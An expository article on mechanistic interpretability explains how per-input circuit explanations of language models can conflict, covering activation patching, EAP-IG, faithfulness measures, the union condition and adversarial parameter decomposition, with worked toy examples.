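# When explanations of a neural network's behaviour on single inputs disagree

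## How a network is explained one input at a time

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. In much of this work, a researcher takes a single prompt, notes the model's output and searches for the few internal parts that produced it. The result is a *per-input explanation*, which names the parts responsible for that one output and treats the rest as unimportant.

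Two such explanations can each be good on their own input and still not fit into a single account of the model. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation of one prompt includes A and treats B as unimportant, while an explanation of a similar prompt does the reverse. Each reproduces the model's answer on its own prompt. But if A and B were both unimportant, a researcher could delete both without harm, and the model fails when both are deleted. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a model like this as a toy example and reports something close to it in a real model. The problem matters to anyone who relies on a collection of explanations, such as an auditor who must judge a model after examining some of its answers.

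LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The simple model shows which features of that input mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects this earlier work on input features to current research on internal mechanisms.

### The transformer as a running sum

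Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most circuit research now uses. At each token position the model keeps a running sum, the *residual stream*, which starts as the embedding. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and usually an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each head or MLP block takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. If the stream entering an attention layer is $x$ and the heads compute $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the stream leaving it is $x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots$, and the MLP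 block then adds one more term. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every possible next token, called the token's *logit*. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Every component adds its output to the same sum, so the output of an early head reaches every later part directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. Its nodes are the *components* (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), and an edge runs from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and its graph has 32,491 edges. A *circuit* is a small set of a model's internal parts, with their connections, said to produce a given behaviour.

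Components are coarse, since a single MLP block holds thousands of neurons. The five models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. What a network represents does not always line up with single neurons, however, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs on a given input) as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. These entries, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. But other lists are possible, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes from this that features are underdetermined as mechanisms.

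### What removing a part can show

To find out whether a part matters, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The crudest method sets the contribution to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average value of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each contribution with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name a head is carrying but keeps the information that it is carrying a name.

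The most targeted version is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the one it has on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the language of the prompt, but may not affect the parts that recall the fact. A patch can only reveal parts that deal with a difference between the two prompts, so it misses parts that deal only with what the prompts share, even when the answer depends on them.

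Patching can be done in two directions, which test different things. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted one. If the behaviour breaks, the part was *necessary*. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean activation. If the behaviour returns, the part was *sufficient*. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small examples to show that the two tests are not symmetric. In the first, a part C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply theirs. Noising A alone breaks the answer, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Denoising A alone restores the answer, but noising A alone doesn't change it, because B still supplies what C needs. In a network with redundant parts, testing one part at a time for necessity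 can therefore make each of them look dispensable.

Necessity and sufficiency also apply to whole circuits. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed. Neither property makes it unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common habit of reporting a successful patch as the discovery of "the" mechanism, when another set of parts might have worked equally well.

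### One prompt from start to finish

A language model given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it has become the field's standard example.

The researcher first chooses what to explain. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". An explanation of this number covers why the model favours one name over the other, but not why it predicts a name at all. GPT-2 small does the task well. Across 100,000 such sentences, its average logit difference is 3.56, and it gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

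The next step is to write a corrupted prompt for comparison. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Other changes lead to other explanations. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John", and patching traces where the model holds the identity and position of the indirect object. If all the names change, patching traces every part involved in the task.

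The researcher then scores each edge. The exact method patches each edge separately and records the change in the logit difference, which takes tens of thousands of runs for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change between the two prompts in the activation at the sending end of the edge by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a small change at the receiving end. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

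The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared such scores with the results of real patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). One reason is that the output can be flat near the clean prompt even when a large change would affect it. Suppose a head's contribution is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises one for one with the contribution until the contribution reaches 1, then stays level. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the head's EAP score is zero.

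Hanna and colleagues mend this by measuring the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and taking the average. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, and it scores the edge from part $u$ to part $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

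Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two whole prompts, and $L$ is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The derivative is taken at the input of $v$. The blended prompts in the sum are vectors, part "John" and part "Sally", that match no real sentence. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. In the example of the flat output, if the head's contribution grows evenly along the path, the five points fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.6. This is below the true value of 1 but much better than zero, and more steps would bring it closer.

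After scoring the parts of the network, the researcher keeps those with the highest scores. Li and Subramani keep a fixed share of the components for each prompt, from 1% to 30%. Hanna and colleagues select edges by a greedy search. A smaller circuit is easier to understand but less likely to reproduce the behaviour, and the method itself does not determine the right size.

Finally, the researcher tests the circuit by running the clean prompt again while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. The score is $(c - b')/(b - b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's logit differences on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $c$ is the circuit's logit difference in this test. For example, if the model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that reaches 3.0 scores 0.86. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 0.85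 with 1–2% of the edges. The score can be unreliable on a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give a multiple-choice question on which the model's logit difference was nearly the same for the clean and corrupted prompts, so the denominator was tiny and a circuit scored 2.15. They use a bounded version that penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model.

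A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for that output and that way of removing the rest, but much may still be missing from it. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit. They also devised a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. When they searched for the set of heads whose removal made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete.

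A circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers much more often than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) compared several IOI circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit may therefore be a poor guide to why a model made a mistake.

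### How closely an explanation is fitted to its input

The circuits of Wang and Zhang describe a task, averaged over many prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this practice assumes the model processes all examples of the task in the same way. Explaining each input separately avoids this assumption but loses the benefit of averaging. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez recovered about 65% of its IOI performance when they scored edges over the whole dataset, but less than 50% on average when they scored them on each prompt alone. They attribute the lower figure to noise in the gradients, which averaging would reduce, and to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how they act in combination.

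Methods for explaining a network's behaviour on one prompt differ in how much they can be adjusted to fit that prompt. The least adjustable methods select from a fixed set of parts by a fixed rule, as Li and Subramani do for their per-input circuits. The parts are the architecture's heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores them, and the researcher chooses what percentage to keep. The prompt determines which components are kept, but nobody adjusts the selection to improve the result on that prompt.

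An explanation is less constrained when it selects parts for each input from a learned dictionary. These parts may be the features of a sparse autoencoder, the units of a replacement model, which stands in for parts of the original network, or the pieces into which parameter decomposition splits the weights (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Training has shaped the parts themselves, and a large enough dictionary may contain entries that are useful for only a narrow range of inputs. Still, the same dictionary has to work for every input, so an entry useful only for the Mary and John prompt would be included only if training favoured it over the alternatives.

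Optimising the selection afresh for one prompt gives the researcher the most freedom. The researcher searches for whatever small set of parts best reproduces this one output, and even 156 components allow $2^{156}$ candidate sets. The parts may be heads and MLP blocks or the entries of a learned dictionary; Bushnaq and colleagues, for instance, also optimise selections of their pieces for specific behaviours. A good score means something different here, because the search has already used it to choose the winning set and has used no other prompt. In statistical terms, the selection is trained and tested on the same single example.

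Even a search over ten circuits can greatly reduce the number of edges needed to explain a prompt. Wu and Barez computed edge scores on the original prompt and on nine paraphrases of it (for IOI, nine other prompts from the dataset). They built a circuit from each set of scores and kept the one that best reproduced the model's output on the original prompt. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, this reached a faithfulness of 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model, while scoring on the original prompt alone required 51.7%.

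Wu and Barez compare the procedure to a lottery with a winning ticket, but they have some evidence that the winning circuit reflects the network's computation and not just luck. For one randomly chosen IOI prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of its candidate circuits and in the circuit for the whole task, each with a budget of 500 edges. In a separate gender bias experiment, they switched off the gender-related features found in the best and the worst circuit for each of 32 prompts. This reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The winning circuits therefore do seem to contain more of what drives the output, although the IOI circuits all shared only 66 of their 500 edges.

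## When two explanations conflict and when they only differ

Two explanations *conflict* when their claims cannot all be true of the same network. Explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, a language model may use different parts to add two numbers than to complete a sentence about Mary and John. Explanations of the two outputs should then name different parts, and this difference is no reason to doubt either explanation.

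Whether two explanations conflict depends on how much the researchers claim. Several different sets of a network's parts can each be enough to produce an output, so researchers who claim only that their set is enough seldom contradict each other. They often do if they also claim that the rest of the network is unimportant.

Explanations can conflict in four ways. Two explanations of the same output may be incompatible, or different outputs may have the same explanation. A part of the network may have opposite roles in two explanations. The parts named for two inputs may also stop giving the right answers when a researcher keeps both sets together.

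### Two explanations of one input

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as conflicting if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. They may differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out. Explanations with different goals, or at different levels of detail, can be compatible.

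To see how many rival explanations a network allows, researchers trained a tiny one, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron counts as an OR gate if the threshold between "off" and "on" is 0.5, and as an AND gate if it is 1.5. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of how one network computes XOR.

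This definition of conflict is broader than logical contradiction. Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR on its own, and a contradiction arises only when someone calls one of them *the* mechanism or concludes that the neurons outside it do nothing.

The same distinction matters in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model favour "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Two explanations can therefore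 name different neurons and both be true, as long as neither claims that only its neurons can change the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Claims about which layers mainly produce a behaviour are harder to reconcile. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Of the 7,561 resulting statements, 47.9% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 43.6% mainly to late layers. Mahale calls the two most common statements contradictory, and they are if both describe the model. But some of the disagreement may come from the settings, which include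 different ways of removing parts of the model and different measures of success, and so test slightly different things. With the measure of success, the most influential setting, held fixed, 59% of pairs of statements still differed, although the statements also covered the circuit's size.

### The same explanation for different outputs

If the same reason accompanies two different outputs, it cannot be the whole reason for either. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two scores. They consider explanations that point to a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra". Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction on input $x$, let $e(x)$ be the explanation, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which inputs come. The *consistency* of the explanation at $x$ is

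$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big),$$

the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction. The *sufficiency* is

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;A(x',e(x))\big),$$

where $A(x',\pi)$ means that property $\pi$ is true of $x'$, whatever explanation $x'$ itself receives. Averaging either score over all inputs gives a score for the whole set of explanations.

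Suppose a classifier labels four photographs "savannah", each with the explanation "contains a zebra". A fifth photograph shows a zebra in a zoo, and the classifier labels it "city", with the explanation "contains a fence". If the five are equally likely, the zebra explanation has a consistency of 1, because all four photographs that receive it have the same label. Its sufficiency is only 4/5, because five photographs contain a zebra and one has a different label. Something in the fifth photograph outweighed the zebra, and the zebra explanation did not show that this could happen.

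Dasgupta and colleagues report the same pattern in a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One rule served as the explanation for 2,364 people, and the classifier predicted the lower income for all of them. But 7,438 people fit the rule, and the classifier predicted the higher income for 389 of them, so the rule's sufficiency was 0.95. A narrower rule had a sufficiency of 0.98 but served as the explanation for only 53 people.

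If explanations are so narrow that every input has its own, nobody can estimate either score from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give identical explanations on every sample a researcher draws, even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5. Circuits with hundreds of edges will rarely match exactly on two prompts, so finding no conflicts of this form among them is weak evidence that there are none. Coarser descriptions make the test possible. SHAP, a method that assigns a score to each input feature, is perfectly consistent in theory, but its estimated consistency on the census data was only 0.02. Rounding the feature scores raised the estimate to as much as 0.95.

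In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues apply the same principle to separately trained networks. If two networks make different predictions for the same image, identical explanations of those predictions count as inconsistent.

Two circuit explanations can list the same parts for different answers without conflicting. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another. A list of those heads would have low consistency because it accompanies both answers, but it could be correct both times. To account for the answer, the explanation must also include which name the heads copied.

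### A part with opposite roles

A part of a network can raise the score for "her" on one prompt and lower it on another, because its contribution depends on the input. Explanations of the two prompts can therefore differ and both be right. For example, each subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues extract from a model's weights is a rank-one matrix, which computes a single number from the incoming activations and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. When the number changes sign, the subcomponent pushes the output in the opposite direction. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some evidence that certain subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the number was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The two roles would conflict only if a researcher assigned both to the same input, or claimed that either one was what the subcomponent does in general.

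Different ablation methods can also make the same part of a model seem both important and unimportant for the same answer. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12 between questions. The model needs this constant signal, but there is no evidence that the neurons carry anything specific to the question. "These neurons matter" and "these neurons do not matter" contradict each other only when the ablation methods are left out.

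### When the named parts fail together

An auditor who has explanations of two inputs will want to combine them, and the simplest way is to keep all the parts that either explanation names. Let $f(x\mid S)$ be the model's output on input $x$ when a researcher keeps the parts in the set $S$ and removes the rest. If $S_1$ explains $x_1$ and $S_2$ explains $x_2$, the *union condition* is

$$f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_2).$$

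Bushnaq and colleagues say this condition allows explanations of single inputs to combine into an account of the model's behaviour on many inputs. It can fail even when each explanation works perfectly on its own input.

In one example, a model must continue "Anna lost" with "her" and "Tom lost" with "his". The score is the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his", so a positive score means "her" is the more likely of the two. The score is the sum of contributions from three parts of the model.

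| | Input 1: "Anna lost" | Input 2: "Tom lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | +3 | +3 |
| Part B | −4 | −4 |
| Part C | +2 | 0 |
| Full model | +1 ("her") | −1 ("his") |

On input 1, A alone gives +3, so the model still answers "her", and {A} looks like a good explanation. On input 2, B alone gives −4, so the model still answers "his", and {B} looks like a good explanation too. But A and B together give 3 − 4 = −1 on both inputs, so the model answers "his" on both, which is wrong for Anna (input 1) but right for Tom (input 2).

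The explanation of input 1, {A}, is wrong because it omits C. In the full model, B pushes towards "his" and C helps A to outweigh it, so removing C alone changes the answer. Removing B and C together hides C's importance, because it also removes the part that C was needed to counter. The explanation of input 2, {B}, only drew attention to the part that exposes this error. C is also the only part that contributes differently to the two inputs, so neither explanation includes the reason the model answers differently for Anna and Tom.

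There was a warning sign before anyone combined the two explanations: A alone scored +3 on input 1, higher than the full model's +1. A set of parts can beat the full model only if the parts outside it were, on balance, working against the output. On the faithfulness scale, where 0 is the model with everything removed and 1 is the full model, {A} scores 3. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, argue that researchers have used this scale for two purposes that need separate measures. If $f_k$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, their measures are

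$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f_k\,dk\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f_k|\,dk.$$

The first measure rewards a method for finding parts that help the model perform the task. The second penalises any departure from the model's own behaviour. A faithfulness of 3 raises the first measure but counts as an error of 2 in the second, so only the second penalises a method for leaving out parts that work against the task.

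In practice, some circuits score higher than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence in a small model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 attention heads did better alone than the intact model. The paper's explanation is that the omitted late heads act on balance as "brakes".

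A high faithfulness score is a reason to look for opposing parts, but it does not show that an explanation is wrong. On input 2, {B} gives −4 and the full model gives −1, so {B} has a faithfulness of 4, but no combination of the other parts can overturn {B}'s answer.

### Requiring every larger set to work

The test that {A} passed was too easy, because it removed everything else at once. A stricter test also tries every set that contains the named parts. If $P$ is the set of all parts, $S$ explains $x$ only if

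$$f(x\mid T)\text{ is right for every }T\text{ with }S\subseteq T\subseteq P.$$

In the example, {A} now fails on input 1 because {A, B} gives −1, and {C} fails because {B, C} gives −2. {A, C} passes, since it gives +5 alone and +1 with B. On input 2, {B} also passes, since it gives −4 alone, −1 with A, −4 with C and −1 with both. The union of {A, C} and {B} is the full model, which is right on both inputs.

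Let $S_1$ meet the stricter requirement on $x_1$ and $S_2$ meet it on $x_2$. Then the union condition always holds, meaning that $S_1$ and $S_2$ combined give the right answer on both inputs.

1. Since $S_1\subseteq S_1\cup S_2$, the output $f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)$ is right.
2. Since $S_2\subseteq S_1\cup S_2$, the output $f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$ is right.

The same argument covers any number of inputs, but with more than two, checking the union condition pair by pair is not enough. Suppose that on one input part D contributes +3, E and F contribute −2 each, and G contributes +2, so the full model scores +1. If {D} is the explanation of this input, it still holds after a union with {E} or with {F}, because the score is +1 either way, but a union with both lowers the score to −1.

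Meeting the stricter requirement does not rule out redundancy. When either of two mechanisms is enough, as in the toy example of Wang and colleagues, each meets the requirement alone, and so do both together. Checking the requirement therefore won't catch the mistake of treating both as dispensable. Catching it requires removing the named parts as well, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their IOI circuit. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete in this sense to be "relatively unique".

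The stricter requirement can also make explanations much larger. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and six parts, whose outputs it combines by XOR:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

The repeated parts cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ each output $x_2$ on every input, but their union always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is 1. Two perfect explanations of the same function can therefore fail the union condition. An explanation must include all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ to remain correct on every input whatever other parts are added, although $v_1$ alone computes the function.

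Hadad and colleagues call a test of circuits *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Every circuit that passes such a test also meets the stricter requirement. They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to work for a whole range of inputs and for every combination of values that the excluded parts could take over a range at least as wide. Such a test already covers the case where an excluded part returns to its normal value, provided that any mixture of possible values also counts as possible. On four small vision networks, circuits found in the usual way, by setting excluded parts to zero or to their average, stayed accurate under all such replacements in only 33–63% of cases. Circuits found with a formal proof of robustness always stayed accurate and were about the same size. But on one of the networks, the proof-based search took an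 average of 90 minutes, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second.

A language model has far too many larger sets for anyone to check them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample combinations at random. They also use *adversarial ablation*, in which they search for the most damage they can do to the output by wholly or partly removing the supposedly unimportant parts. They chose this approach partly to exclude decompositions that merely memorise the answer to each input, like a lookup table.

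Bushnaq and colleagues do not recommend requiring complete robustness. An adversary with enough freedom can change the output by combining many tiny effects from parts that hardly matter, so this requirement would rule out short explanations that most researchers would accept. They leave open how much robustness is enough, but suggest that an explanation should at least survive the ablations a researcher is likely to perform.

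## Explanations pruned to a single prompt

The three-part model that chose between "her" and "his" was a made-up example, but Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in a real language model. For each of two nearly identical prompts, one about a princess and one about a prince, they found six small parts of the model that were enough to produce the right pronoun. The two sets had no parts in common. When the researchers searched for the most harmful way to put other parts back, the six parts for the princess prompt no longer produced "her".

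They found these parts with *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in spring 2026. It builds on two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which researchers had tried mainly on toy models.

### Splitting the weights

VPD rewrites each of a network's weight matrices $W$ as a sum

$$W=\sum_{c}U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

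where every term $U_cV_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one subcomponent, $V_c$ determines the number it computes from the activations, and $U_c$ is its fixed output vector. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because networks seem to pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Training keeps it small, and no explanation may count it as important.

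There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. To choose a useful one, VPD trains a second network alongside the subcomponents. This network takes the model's activations as input and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ at each token position. If $g=0$, removing the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. If $g=1$, the subcomponent must be kept. Training penalises high importances, so it favours sums in which only a few subcomponents are needed for each input. A second penalty applies to subcomponents that are important very often, which favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

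To check the importances, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

A subcomponent with $g=1$ keeps its full strength whatever $r$ is, while one with $g=0$ can have any strength from zero to full. With $g=0.4$ and $r=0.5$, the strength is 0.7. The masked network should give almost the same output as the original for every choice of the numbers $r$. This is the requirement that every larger set must work, extended to partial removals.

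Training samples these choices both at random and adversarially. For the *random reconstruction loss*, each $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For the *adversarial reconstruction loss*, an optimiser adjusts the $r$'s step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Both losses measure the error as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. SPD relied on random masks, which mostly test the average case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, their search could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

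The decomposed model is small by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition left out the embeddings and split the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position. Using the importances as masks raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute.

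### One invented part per input

Why is it not enough that the named parts reproduce the output? Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a decomposition that is perfect by this standard and worthless as an explanation. For every input $x$ in the training set, invent a component $\theta_x$ such that a network with only these weights gives the original output on $x$:

$$f(x\mid\theta_x)=f(x\mid\theta),$$

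where $\theta$ stands for the real weights. Give $\theta_x$ an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. Then add one last component, $\theta-\sum_x\theta_x$, which makes the total equal the real weights, and give it an importance of 0 everywhere.

Every input now has an exact explanation with a single component. But anyone could have made these components from the model's outputs without looking inside it. They amount to a lookup table, which doesn't show how the model computes its answers or help with new inputs.

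Putting one unimportant component back would expose this trick, but removing them all at once never would. On input $x_1$, the component $\theta_{x_2}$ has an importance of 0, so its mask may take any value up to 1. At 1, the network runs on the weights $\theta_{x_1}+\theta_{x_2}$, and nothing in the construction makes these weights give the right output on $x_1$, so the two explanations fail the union condition.

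A lookup table is an extreme case, but milder versions of the problem arise in training. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which replace each MLP block with a wider network that has only a few active features at a time. Some of these transcoders learned to reproduce the model's final output while each one received activations that already contained the errors of those before it. They raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.32 under those conditions, but by 1.6–2.2 when given clean activations. Faithful copies of the blocks should have done about equally well in both conditions, so the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another. VPD raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 in either condition. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model whose true mechanism is known. Transcoders that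 write to several layers could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers.

Another symptom is that training seems to split general features into narrower ones when researchers enlarge the dictionary of parts. With eight times as many entries, 57.0% of a transcoder's features had more than one close match in the larger dictionary, compared with 2.7% for VPD. If this splitting continued far enough, the dictionary would have one entry per input.

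### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important somewhere in a prompt like this, but most relate to other words or other possible continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore froze the subcomponents and optimised a new set of importances for this one prediction, keeping the importances low and the probability of "her" high.

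They did this with two tests. In one, they used the candidate importances directly as masks, so a part with an importance of 0 was always absent, and six parts were left. In the other, they used random and adversarial masks, so a part with an importance of 0 could be absent, present or anything in between, and 150 parts were left.

| Probability of "her" (0.586 in the full model) | Six-part graph | 150-part graph |
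|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The researchers drew each result as an *attribution graph*, which shows for one prompt how strongly each internal part influenced later parts and the output. The strength of the edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

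where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and the star means that the gradient follows only the direct route, not routes through other subcomponents. An edge is therefore strong if its source is active and important and its target is sensitive to it. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone, since it records the size of each influence on this prompt but not the function behind it.

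The six-part graph is easy to read. Four of its parts carry the information that "princess" is female through the first MLP block and then to the position of "lost" by attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Together the six parts seem to explain "her" completely, and random masks strengthen that impression. They also give "her" a probability of 0.895 on "The lady lost her crown", though only 0.275 with random masks. At least one of them matters in the full model too, since removing the last part of the gender pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his".

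Still, an attack of only four optimisation steps brings the probability of "her" almost to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six parts can produce the answer but cannot suppress pathways that lead to other answers. In the full model, some of the remaining parts push towards other words and others counteract that push. The six-part graph leaves out both groups, just as {A} left out both B and C. Random masks rarely expose this problem, because they seldom keep the parts that push towards other words while removing the parts that counteract them. When the researchers pruned with random masks alone, they got a 14-part graph that failed the attack just as badly.

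Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the company's account of its work for general readers, points to the same two pathways in the graph and says that together they lead to "her". But the technical paper calls its description far from complete. The two pathways consist of almost exactly the six parts that failed, so a reader who remembers only the pathways is left with the explanation that fails under the attack.

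#### Is the comparison fair?

The six-part graph gives "her" a higher probability than the model does. This was a warning sign in the three-part example, but here it doesn't distinguish the good graph from the bad one, because the 150-part graph gives "her" an even higher probability. Both graphs overshoot because the pruning objective rewards raising the probability of "her" without limit. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative objective, matching the model's whole probability distribution at that position, which would remove this incentive.

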